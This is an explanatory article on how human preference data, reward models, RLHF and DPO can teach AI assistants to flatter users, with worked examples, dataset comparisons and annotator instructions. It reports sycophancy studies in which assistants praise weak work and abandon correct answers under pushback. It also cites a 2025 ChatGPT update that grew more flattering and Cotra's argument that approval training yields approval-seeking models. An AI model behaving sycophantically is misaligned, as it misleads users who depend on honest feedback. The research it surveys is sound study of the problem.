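# What human preference data rewards in the way AI assistants address users

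## How people's choices between replies train an assistant

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example replies to example requests, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Finally, in preference training, developers show people two or more replies to the same request, record which reply each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more replies like the ones people chose.

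The best-known form of this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports tests in which people preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

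A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more replies and a record of which reply someone preferred. That person, called an annotator, may be a paid worker, a survey participant or a user voting on a website. Developers collect these choices because nobody can write a formula for a good reply. Lambert gives a further, practical reason in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

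### One comparison

Suppose a user pastes in a poem and writes, "I wrote this after my grandmother died. I think it's ready to send to a magazine, though the title may be too long. What do you think?" The poem is weak. Its images are stock, the metre breaks down halfway through, and the nine-word title gives away the ending. The model generates two replies. Reply A calls the poem beautiful and tells the user to send it off. Reply B briefly lists the faults and advises the user to revise first. An annotator reads both and picks A.

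The record of that choice consists of the prompt, the chosen reply (A) and the rejected reply (B). Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one reply, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes.

The data used for training usually doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing a reply. The annotator may have preferred A for its praise, thought it unkind to correct the metre of someone in mourning, liked a confident answer, or found B tedious. The choice also doesn't establish that A is right. It shows only that one person thought A was better than B, and both replies may be wrong. Another annotator might well have picked B. Ouyang and colleagues found that the people who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions.

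### From choices to a score

One verdict on one poem is of little use by itself, since few users will ever send that poem again. Developers therefore train a reward model to score any reply to any prompt, including replies that no annotator has seen. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of word probabilities. For reply A, this number is written r(A).

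The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which people have since used to rank chess players and sports teams:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Lambert derives the formula in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. Each competitor has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined, so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert then writes each strength as e raised to a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the competitor's own strength gives the sigmoid of its score minus its opponent's.

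If two replies have equal scores, the predicted split is even. If their scores differ by 1, about 73% of choices should go to the higher-scoring reply. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators choose the higher-scoring reply, so it can also be calculated from their choices. If annotators pick praise over criticism 55 times in 100, the score difference is about 0.2.

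Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If, early in training, the model scores the praise 0.4 and the criticism 0.9, the formula gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 38%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.97, and each training step reduces the loss by raising r(A) and lowering r(B). If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 0.47 and the adjustment smaller, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it most.

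InstructGPT's reward model was trained this way on comparisons of replies to 33,000 prompts. Over that many comparisons, features that are more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones tend to raise the score. If annotators favor replies that praise weak poems, essays and business plans, a reward model can learn to score praise higher. If they choose praise about as often as they reject it, the effects roughly cancel. The training does not distinguish between choices made on the merits and choices made out of kindness.

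### Three uses of the data

In RLHF proper, the assistant writes replies to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, so the quantity the algorithm tries to raise is, on average:

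r(reply) − β × log(new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply)

The averaged penalty is called a KL penalty, and the number β sets its strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is used. A reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it was fitted on, so an assistant whose replies are very different can get high scores for text nobody would like. The penalty also keeps replies varied; without it, training might settle on one high-scoring answer.

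There is an exact expression for the best trade-off: the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). So β matters a good deal to anyone worried about flattery. Take the 55–45 preference for praise, and a starting model that is equally likely to produce either reply. With β at 1, the ideal solution simply reproduces the annotators' split. With β at 0.1, it produces the praise about seven times as often as the criticism. (Real training runs only approximate the ideal.)

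Best-of-N sampling is much simpler. The assistant writes N replies to a prompt (say, sixteen), the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. As Lambert points out, the assistant does not change, so the method is a handy way for researchers to find out what a reward model scores highly. Developers can also fine-tune the assistant on the highest-scoring replies, which is called rejection sampling.

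Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the expression for the ideal solution around. If the best new probability follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the new probability: it equals β times the logarithm of new over old, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is the same for both replies in a pair, so it vanishes from the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. What remains is a formula for the annotator's choice written entirely in the assistant's own probabilities:

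P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × [log(new/old for A) − log(new/old for B)])

Training then makes the recorded choices more probable under this formula. For the poem, developers raise the probability of the praise relative to the criticism, comparing each with its probability before training. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes runs in which the chosen reply also becomes less probable, but more slowly than the rejected one. The same chapter notes that most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain a language model's judgments rather than people's.

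DPO and RLHF have the same objective and can use the same records of people's choices. If those choices favor flattery, switching methods does not remove the problem.

### Agreement, sycophancy, emotional validation and warmth

Reply A pleased the annotator, but "pleasing" covers several things that research papers and news stories often run together. The user with the poem could receive any of these:

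| | Example reply | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "Yes, the title is too long." | Endorses a claim or stance in the user's message, right or wrong |
| Sycophancy | "It's ready. I wouldn't change a word." | Agrees or praises where the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance |
| Emotional validation | "Of course you wanted to write about her. Missing her this much makes sense." | Treats the user's feelings or reactions as understandable or justified |
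| Warmth | "Thank you for sharing this! Let's work on the metre together, starting with the second stanza." | Takes a friendly, caring or encouraging tone |

The title is too long, so the assistant is right to agree with the user about it. Contradicting the user to show independence would be worse advice. Warmth is a matter of tone, so a warm reply can still give bad news, as the one in the table does when it tells the user that the metre needs work. A reply can also be sycophantic without being warm, as in "Publishable. No changes needed."

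Sycophancy is hard to define. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief, an assumption or a flattering view of themselves; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift reduces what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by omitting a caveat, leaving a premise unexamined or expressing more certainty than the evidence allows. Genuine agreement, appropriate empathy and changing an answer because the user has produced new evidence are not sycophantic under this rule, because they don't meet the third condition.

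Their example is similar to the one about the poem. A user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply says the introduction has strengths and suggests checking before submission whether it motivates the problem. The other agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against revising much. Both replies acknowledge the user's view, but only the second is sycophantic, even if it states nothing false.

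The rule is sensible, but applying it still takes judgment. When three annotators used it on 48 test items, their agreement on the final label was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is respectable for a small pilot, but it means that people with written guidelines will sometimes disagree about whether a reply is sycophantic.

Published tests differ in what they count as sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three existing tests on the same models. One counts how often a model sides with a user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Many such questions have no settled answer, so this test measures agreement. Another counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user pushes back, which is sycophancy by almost any definition. The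 third uses requests for personal advice and includes emotional validation in its score. SmolLM3, a small open model, had a sycophancy score of 92% on the opinion test and 43% on the pushback test.

### The early concern

The suspicion that training models on human approval encourages flattery predates ChatGPT. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) argued that human evaluators will sometimes approve of behavior that only looks good, so training a powerful model on their approval could produce a "Sycophant", a model that pursues approval regardless of the long-run consequences. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions after pretraining alone, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed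 this tendency.

That second finding is still hard to reconcile with the first argument. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants often gave the same text more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. The researchers concluded that human preference judgments were likely part of the cause, and many later papers have repeated this explanation without testing it against the earlier stages of training.

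Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning had already brought the models most or all of the way to their final scores. Yao and colleagues found that every pretrained model they examined deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving up an answer because the user objects was largely absent in those models, but it appeared in every model that had been through later training.

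So annotators could reward flattery without being the main reason that assistants flatter. The first question is whether annotators' choices reward agreement itself, sycophancy, emotional validation, or just a warm tone. The second is whether fitting a reward model and the training that follows pass that preference on to the assistant, or whether the assistant would have addressed users in much the same way without it.

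## Which replies are compared, who judges them and on what scale

Companies keep most of the preference data behind the leading assistants private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with the methods for collecting it. Most of the published evidence on what annotators reward therefore comes from a few public datasets, which differ in ways that affect what researchers can learn from them about flattery.

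Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, collected the HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents conversations between chatbots and people recruited around the world, often about controversial subjects. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, which Meta built to capture differences in what people want from a chatbot.

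| Dataset | Size | Source of the replies | Judge | What the judge records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | Anthropic's own models, two replies at a time | Paid crowdworkers chatting with the model | The better reply (in one part, the more harmful one) and how strong the preference is |
| Chatbot Arena | No fixed size; visitors keep voting | Usually two different models | Visitors with questions of their own | One reply, or a tie |
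| PRISM | 68,371 scored replies to 27,172 messages | 21 models from many developers | 1,500 survey participants | A score from 1 to 100 for each reply |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 four-way choices | One Llama model | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | The best of four replies, often with a written reason |

The dataset sizes are not all in the same unit. Each four-way choice in Community Alignment yields three pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply, so the dataset contains about 700,000 pairs, although the three pairs from one choice are far from independent. The HH-RLHF figure is Zhang and colleagues' count; the batches Bai and colleagues describe total about 162,000.

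Stanford Human Preferences, which researchers often call the Reddit data, is unusual because nobody asks readers to compare its replies. The replies are answers people posted on Reddit, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred, though people vote for many reasons. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has a language model predict these votes and tells the model that people often upvote an answer because it is interesting or entertaining.

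### A preference needs two different replies

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(replies | prompt) × Pr(choice | replies, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". Only the last factor reflects annotators' tastes in replies, but the other two determine which of those tastes can show up in the data.

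If the model praises every poem, both replies to the weak poem about the user's grandmother will call it beautiful, and the annotator will be choosing between two kinds of praise. A thousand such choices would not show whether people prefer praise to criticism. If a reward model were fitted to them, its score for a critical reply would be a guess. Movva and colleagues call the features on which a dataset's replies differ its measurable preferences, and the features that predict annotators' choices its expressed preferences.

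PRISM gets varied replies by using different models. A participant's opening message goes to up to four of the 21 models, and each replies independently at a temperature of 1, which allows a good deal of randomness in word choice. A standing instruction limits replies to 50 words, partly so that length doesn't sway the scores, but this also leaves little room for the caveats that often separate a careful reply from a flattering one. After the first turn, the conversation continues with the highest-scoring model, and the participant sees two replies from that model. Kirk and colleagues found that these were more alike than the opening replies and received closer scores.

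Community Alignment prompts one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write several replies at once that "represent diverse values". On the first turn, the annotator sees three of these and one ordinary reply. On later turns, all four come from the diverse batch. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

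They adopted it because independent replies were very similar. They gave 21 models a set of everyday prompts and looked for replies that expressed traditional values (religion, family, authority) or survival values (economic and physical security). On average, 15% of sets of four independent replies contained at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that expressed survival values. When they told the models to diversify their replies, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

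Zhang and colleagues also tested how the choice of replies affects training. They took PRISM's prompts, obtained replies in three ways, and had an LLM judge (a language model that compares replies in place of a person) pick the more traditional reply each time. They then trained a small Llama model on each set of choices, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and measured how often its answers were more traditional than the original model's. This win rate was 49% with independent replies from one model, so training had not made the answers more traditional. It was 56% with PRISM's own replies from 21 models, and 81% with replies from a single model that had been told to diversify. The judge applied the same preference throughout, so the difference came from the replies. By the same logic, an assistant can learn little about flattery from a dataset in which every reply treats the user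 alike, however strongly the annotators feel about flattery.

PRISM and Community Alignment used the same wording to invite people to talk about their values, but Movva and colleagues found different measurable preferences in the two datasets. PRISM's replies differ in style and tone, and in whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion. Community Alignment's replies are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, or offer optimism or criticism.

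Annotators often compared two replies that agreed or disagreed with the user to about the same degree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate replies to messages in which the user makes a claim. The seven-step scale ran from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly validating it. The chosen and rejected replies were on the same step in 40% of HH-RLHF pairs, 52% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 70% of Community Alignment pairs. Most Community Alignment pairs therefore gave annotators little opportunity to show a preference for agreement, if they had one. Any average over all pairs reflects both how often the replies differ on this scale and which direction annotators prefer when they do.

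Replies can also change as a dataset grows. HH-RLHF's first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used a model that had not yet learned from annotators' choices. The next 52,000 used best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model trained on the first batch picked each reply from several samples, usually 16. The last 22,000 used assistants that Anthropic had trained with RLHF and updated roughly every week. If the early annotators rewarded praise, both replies in a later pair would be more likely to contain it. The later batches could then show a weaker preference for praise even if annotators still liked it as much.

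This probably isn't unique to Anthropic. Developers generally want comparisons between replies from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because each model has its own tendencies. Lambert mentions that Meta collected the data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

### Finding features nobody thought to list

Many studies of preference data start with features that researchers suspect matter, such as length or politeness, and measure each one. Movva and colleagues wanted to find features without naming them in advance, and applied their method to seven datasets, including all five described above. They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

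The method first turns each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four for a typical pair. Because of this limit, the features tend to be things a person can recognize, such as the use of emojis.

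To describe a feature, a language model reads five pairs of replies in which the feature is strong and states what separates the replies. Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the second model's judgments correlate with the autoencoder's values.

So far, nobody has looked at which reply the annotators chose. That comes in a logistic regression, which the researchers run for each feature:

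Pr(A chosen) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × length difference)

The feature is positive when reply A has more of it and negative when reply B does. If b is positive, annotators tend to choose the reply with more of the feature, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of choosing A by e^b. Annotators often prefer longer replies, so without the length term, any feature common in long replies would look popular. Movva and colleagues usually convert the result into a change in win rate, in percentage points.

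The features capture a good part of what can be predicted about annotators' choices. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions score 0.672 on average, against 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. The features also often match the written explanations that many Community Alignment annotators gave for their choices. In 60% of 5,000 cases, at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation, compared with 33% for four inactive features drawn at random.

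Correlations can still mislead. Community Alignment replies that stress environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs, and the reason seemed to be that sustainability was irrelevant to what the user had asked.

The embeddings cover only the replies, because including the prompt did not improve the predictions. This makes flattery harder to study, because agreement depends on what the user said, and the autoencoder can detect it only from the reply's wording. It can pick up the agreement in "Yes, the title is too long", but it may miss a reply that adopts a user's mistaken assumption without comment.

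### Who does the choosing

In HH-RLHF, a crowdworker plays the user, writing a message, reading two replies and picking one to continue the conversation. In most of the data, workers choose the more helpful and honest reply. In the rest, they try to provoke bad behavior and choose the more harmful reply, so anyone training an assistant has to treat the rejected reply as the better one.

Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 workers had contributed about 80% of the data. They kept workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, because they expected people who wrote well to judge well too, and did not screen them on which replies they preferred. When researchers and workers later judged the same 320 or so pairs, they agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A worker who asks for comments on a poem may also have invented the poem and the personal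 details around it for the job, in which case the answer matters little to the worker.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena are real users, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that they may pick whichever reply they personally like. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and were paid £9 an hour. They first answered a survey about themselves and then had about six conversations, which together took 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial, so abortion and religion come up more often in PRISM than they would in everyday use.

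In Community Alignment, annotators first judged replies to preset prompts, which were usually not requests of their own, and then wrote prompts themselves. A Llama model drafted the preset prompts and was instructed to avoid mental and physical health, politics and misinformation, which are subjects where flattery can do harm. Annotators could still raise these subjects themselves, and they wrote every message after the first in a conversation. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so researchers can see how much they disagree.

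People also judge replies inside the products they use. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two replies and asked which they prefer. More often, users click a thumbs up or thumbs down under a single reply. OpenAI used these ratings in a 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering. They cost the company almost nothing to collect and come from people with real requests. But without a second reply to compare, a developer can't tell whether a franker answer would also have earned a thumbs up.

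### Judging the answer to your own question

Most of these people judge replies to messages they wrote themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suspect that this encourages sycophancy. They give two reasons an annotator might favor a reply that agrees with a mistaken user. Agreement may seem kinder or more supportive, even to an annotator who doesn't share the mistake, or the annotator may share the mistake and think the reply is correct. An annotator who wrote the message and meant it shares the mistake by definition.

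Shapira and colleagues' "author-coupling conjecture" is that reward models and assistants are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies than when someone else does. They measured how existing reward models score replies that agree with users and replies that correct them, but didn't test the conjecture by comparing kinds of annotator. Lambert lists a similar question, which he credits to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, as unresolved.

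A clean test of whether authorship affects preferences would have people who wrote the prompts and people who didn't judge the same replies. Comparing existing datasets is a poor substitute, because they also differ in topics, models and instructions. Even within Community Alignment, which has both prompts written by annotators and preset ones, the preset prompts avoid sensitive subjects, so a difference between the two might have nothing to do with authorship.

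The conjecture seems plausible for private beliefs, such as a user's conviction that a poem is ready for a magazine. It is weaker for popular misconceptions, since a stranger is likely to hold them too. Strangers can also be kind, and unlike the user, they have to guess what the user needed. As Lambert points out, a conversation can't continue until somebody has picked a reply, so using a separate judge makes longer exchanges impractical.

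### The same person, asked twice

All of these arrangements assume that annotators have a preference to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they always have one. They searched PRISM for cases in which one participant scored the same exchange, or nearly the same one, more than once. Of the 683 pairs of scores they found, 136 (about 20%) differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the stock greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54.

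The researchers explain the two cases differently. Nobody has a settled view of a greeting, so the participant had to make up a number. The answer about West could seem balanced or evasive, and the score may have depended on which struck the participant at the time. Of 44 exact repeats with widely different scores, the researchers applied the first explanation to 25 and the second to 14. They picked those 44 because the scores were inconsistent, so the shares don't show how common either problem is in PRISM as a whole. Still, much of a chatbot's warm tone comes from stock phrases like that greeting, so preferences about warmth may be among the less reliable ones in the data.

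Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the way PRISM collects scores. Participants move a slider without seeing the number it produces, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise. In the first turn, participants score each reply beside up to three others, so the same greeting might score higher when the other replies are worse. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes a more direct task, and that preferences are likely to be stable when one reply is clearly better.

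Random inconsistency shrinks the differences between a reward model's scores but doesn't favor either side. Inconsistency that leans one way is worse. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a lean in PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, and leaving out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They didn't measure whether inconsistent judgments also lean toward praise or agreement.

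Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that exhausted or distressed annotators may want something different from a reply than rested ones do, and that people who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction, which could bias the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rested annotators choose praise over criticism half the time, exhausted ones do so 70% of the time, and a third of the judgments come from exhausted annotators. Praise then wins 57% of the time overall, and a reward model will learn to score it about 0.27 higher. Collecting more data under the same conditions won't remove the bias, because the extra judgments will share it.

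This is a hypothesis, and the paper describes a plan for testing it but has no measurements of annotators. The paper notes that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and that there is much less about people who compare replies. The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. Anthropic warned the workers who were provoking harmful replies that they might find the material upsetting, and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

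### What each scale keeps

Suppose a parent writes, "I'm helping my daughter with a poster about the Sun. How long does sunlight take to reach us?" The answer is about 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and one reply says just that. The other says, "What a lovely project! It takes about 12 minutes." The annotator vaguely suspects that 12 is too high but likes the friendly opening, and leans very slightly toward the warm reply. What goes into the dataset depends on the form the annotator has to fill in:

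| Format | A likely entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The warm reply | How slight the lean was, and the doubt about accuracy |
| Choice with a tie option | Tie | The lean |
| Eight-point scale, no midpoint | 4, the weakest vote for the warm reply | The reason for the lean |
| Choice among four replies | The warm reply | How the accurate reply compared with the other two |
| Score from 1 to 100 | 74 for the warm reply, 71 for the accurate one | The reason for the difference |
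| Scores by attribute | Warm reply: accuracy 45, friendliness 90. Accurate reply: accuracy 85, friendliness 50 | How much each attribute counts |
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs up for the warm reply | Any comparison with the accurate one |

Developers usually keep only wins and losses for training, so the finer formats matter less than they might. Ties are a problem because the basic Bradley-Terry formula has no place for them. Suppose annotators compare praise with criticism 1,000 times, preferring the praise in 200 comparisons, preferring the criticism in 100 and seeing no difference in 700. If the developers discard the ties, praise wins 67% of the time and scores 0.69 higher than criticism. If they count each tie as half a win for each side, praise wins 55% of the time and scores 0.2 higher. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but discarding the ties makes a mild preference look strong.

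HH-RLHF came close to the first choice. Its annotators used an eight-point scale without a midpoint and were instructed to pick a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad. Bai and colleagues then dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. The annotator's slight preference for "What a lovely project!" would therefore have been left out of the reward model's training data, as would an equally slight preference for the correct figure.

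Kirk and colleagues point out that PRISM's scores show how strongly a person feels and can be turned into a ranking, whereas a ranking can't be turned back into scores. They concede that scoring is harder than choosing, and that one person's 70 may be another person's 90. A three-point gap also means little when the same person can rate the same reply 15 points differently the second time. The extra detail is easily lost when ratings are turned into training pairs. One simple method, Lambert writes, is to match the top-rated reply with a randomly chosen lower one, which treats 74 against 71 the same as 95 against 10.

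Some developers collect both ratings and preferences. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, supplements an earlier set of ratings with preferences between replies. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, covers more tasks and languages. Lambert describes the two as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

Scores by attribute come closest to showing that an annotator traded accuracy for friendliness. PRISM collects such scores, but they would not reveal that trade. Participants rate attributes only for the model whose opening reply they scored highest, so the data would not show that a rejected reply was more accurate. The attributes include factuality, fluency, helpfulness and creativity, but not warmth. A participant who chose a reply for its friendliness could say so only in the comment box at the end of the conversation.

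In Community Alignment, 44% of the choices come with a written explanation. An annotator could mention both the pleasant tone and the suspicion about the 12 minutes there, though the usual training would not use the explanation.

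## What annotators are told to reward

An annotator whose instructions stress accuracy may choose a blunt correction that they would not choose when chatting at home. The choice then reflects both the instructions and the annotator's taste, and so does a reward model trained on it.

Several research teams published all or part of their instructions to annotators between 2022 and 2024. The assistants they trained are now obsolete, but researchers still study datasets such as HH-RLHF, and Lambert still points to OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT as a popular example.

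Four other projects gave some account of their instructions to annotators. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) presents Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons for the model of that name. Volunteers wrote and ranked the replies in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023). *HelpSteer2* (2024) prints the guidelines that NVIDIA's annotators used to rate replies.

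The table compares the annotator instructions on five questions. The HH-RLHF entries come from the expanded instructions, and the InstructGPT entries from the instructions for judging the finished models.

| Instructions | What tone should a reply have? | What if the user is wrong? | Helpfulness or truth? | May annotators look facts up? | What makes a reply better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Polite and friendly, with empathy for personal troubles | Contradict nonsense (sent to selected workers only) | Take great care not to reward falsehoods | Yes, the instructions ask them to | Some examples, but mostly the worker's intuition |
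| InstructGPT | Kind and respectful | Refute the false premise | Truth, in most tasks | Not stated | A page of definitions and trade-offs |
| Sparrow | No insults, and no claims to feelings or a relationship | Don't endorse conspiracy theories; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Raters see search results beside some replies | Whatever the rater thinks best |
| Llama 2 (helpfulness) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | It fulfills the request and provides the information |
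| OpenAssistant | Polite and friendly | Not stated | Both come first | Yes, when labeling a single reply | It follows the guidelines |
| HelpSteer2 | No rating for tone | Tick a box if the reply ignores the mistake | Separate scores | Implied: "unsure" is for facts they can't verify | A description of every score |

### Friendliness without agreement

None of these instructions tells annotators to reward agreement or praise, or explicitly warns them against doing so. HelpSteer2's guidelines, OpenAssistant's guidelines and Sparrow's 23 rules don't mention flattery. Lambert attributes sycophancy to human tendencies that developers often don't think to cover in their labeling criteria.

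Several sets of annotator instructions call for a pleasant manner. Under the expanded HH-RLHF instructions, which Bai and colleagues reproduce in part, the assistant should always be polite and friendly, and helpful in the way a friend or an expert would be. If a worker describes a difficult personal situation, helping "might involve showing empathy and understanding". That is close to a request for emotional validation, though the instructions don't specify whether the reply should also accept the worker's account of who was at fault.

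The same instructions discourage friendliness that doesn't help the user. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. One reply says they sound like really cute pets and asks for a detailed description. The instructions describe this as friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need the description to start helping. Another reply recommends feeding the animals side by side at every meal and supports this with an invented statistic. The instructions describe it as incorrect and overconfident. The reply they call great gives correct advice, modestly worded, and suggests consulting a professional if serious problems arise. A worker who followed these examples would reward less chatter and less confidence than many assistants now produce.

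OpenAssistant tells people writing replies to be polite even to rude users, and to be friendly and approachable unless the user wants something else. Its list for rankers doesn't mention tone, but it does include judging how well each reply follows the guidelines, so politeness presumably counts, but only after accuracy and helpfulness. Contributors who label single replies rate them on a separate scale from rude to polite, which at least lets developers distinguish politeness from quality.

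Sparrow's rules discourage some kinds of warmth. Besides banning insults, they forbid the chatbot to claim feelings or opinions, pretend to have a life history, or build a relationship with the user. DeepMind added the limits on seeming human because people may rely too heavily on a system that does. It also trained a model to spot violations, using conversations many of which came from raters trying to make Sparrow misbehave. In those conversations, the rule against claiming feelings or opinions had the highest violation rate, at 41%, compared with 28% for the rule against relationships and 14% for the rule against insults.

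HelpSteer2 has six scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. An abusive reply fails on safety, but a cold one loses points only if the annotator considers coldness unhelpful. After rating two replies, annotators also recorded which one they preferred and why. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that style came up in 5.9% of these reasons and sycophantic factors in 1.4%, and attribute these low rates to guidance that steered annotators toward substance. That is encouraging, but an annotator who prefers a reply because it is flattering will probably write that it was more helpful, and may believe it.

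### When the user is wrong

The InstructGPT instructions published by Ouyang and colleagues are the most direct on this point. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should reject the premise, since she didn't go to jail, rather than say that the reasons are unclear.

Anthropic made a similar request in a Slack message to selected workers partway through the HH-RLHF project. The company suggested asking the model why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, and said the model should learn to contradict the user. This advice appeared under harmlessness rather than helpfulness. Workers normally picked the more harmful reply in that task, so a worker who asked the question would choose the reply that accepted screws as an ingredient.

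HelpSteer2 covers mistaken users with a checkbox, but its guidelines word it in two ways. In the overview, annotators tick the box if the reply "fails to address a false premise or mistake in the prompt". In the detailed breakdown, they tick it if the instruction is based on a false premise. Under the second wording, the box would apply even to a reply that corrected the user, so anyone using the ticks to study sycophancy would need to find out which wording annotators saw.

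All three are about facts. A user who shares a weak poem and thinks it is ready for a magazine hasn't made a factual error like the one about Hillary Clinton, and no one can look up whether a poem is "beautiful". InstructGPT's definition of truthfulness includes not misleading the user, which a conscientious annotator could apply to empty praise, but its examples concern invented details, conspiracy theories and false news. Under OpenAssistant's guidelines, writers should avoid offering opinions unless the user asks for them, and the user with the poem did ask. Annotators judging feedback on poems, essays and business plans therefore had little guidance beyond their own sense of what was kind or useful.

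### When helpfulness and truth conflict

OpenAI told the annotators labeling InstructGPT's training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed that order. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues excerpt come from the final evaluations, so they describe how people graded the finished models, not what the reward model learned from.

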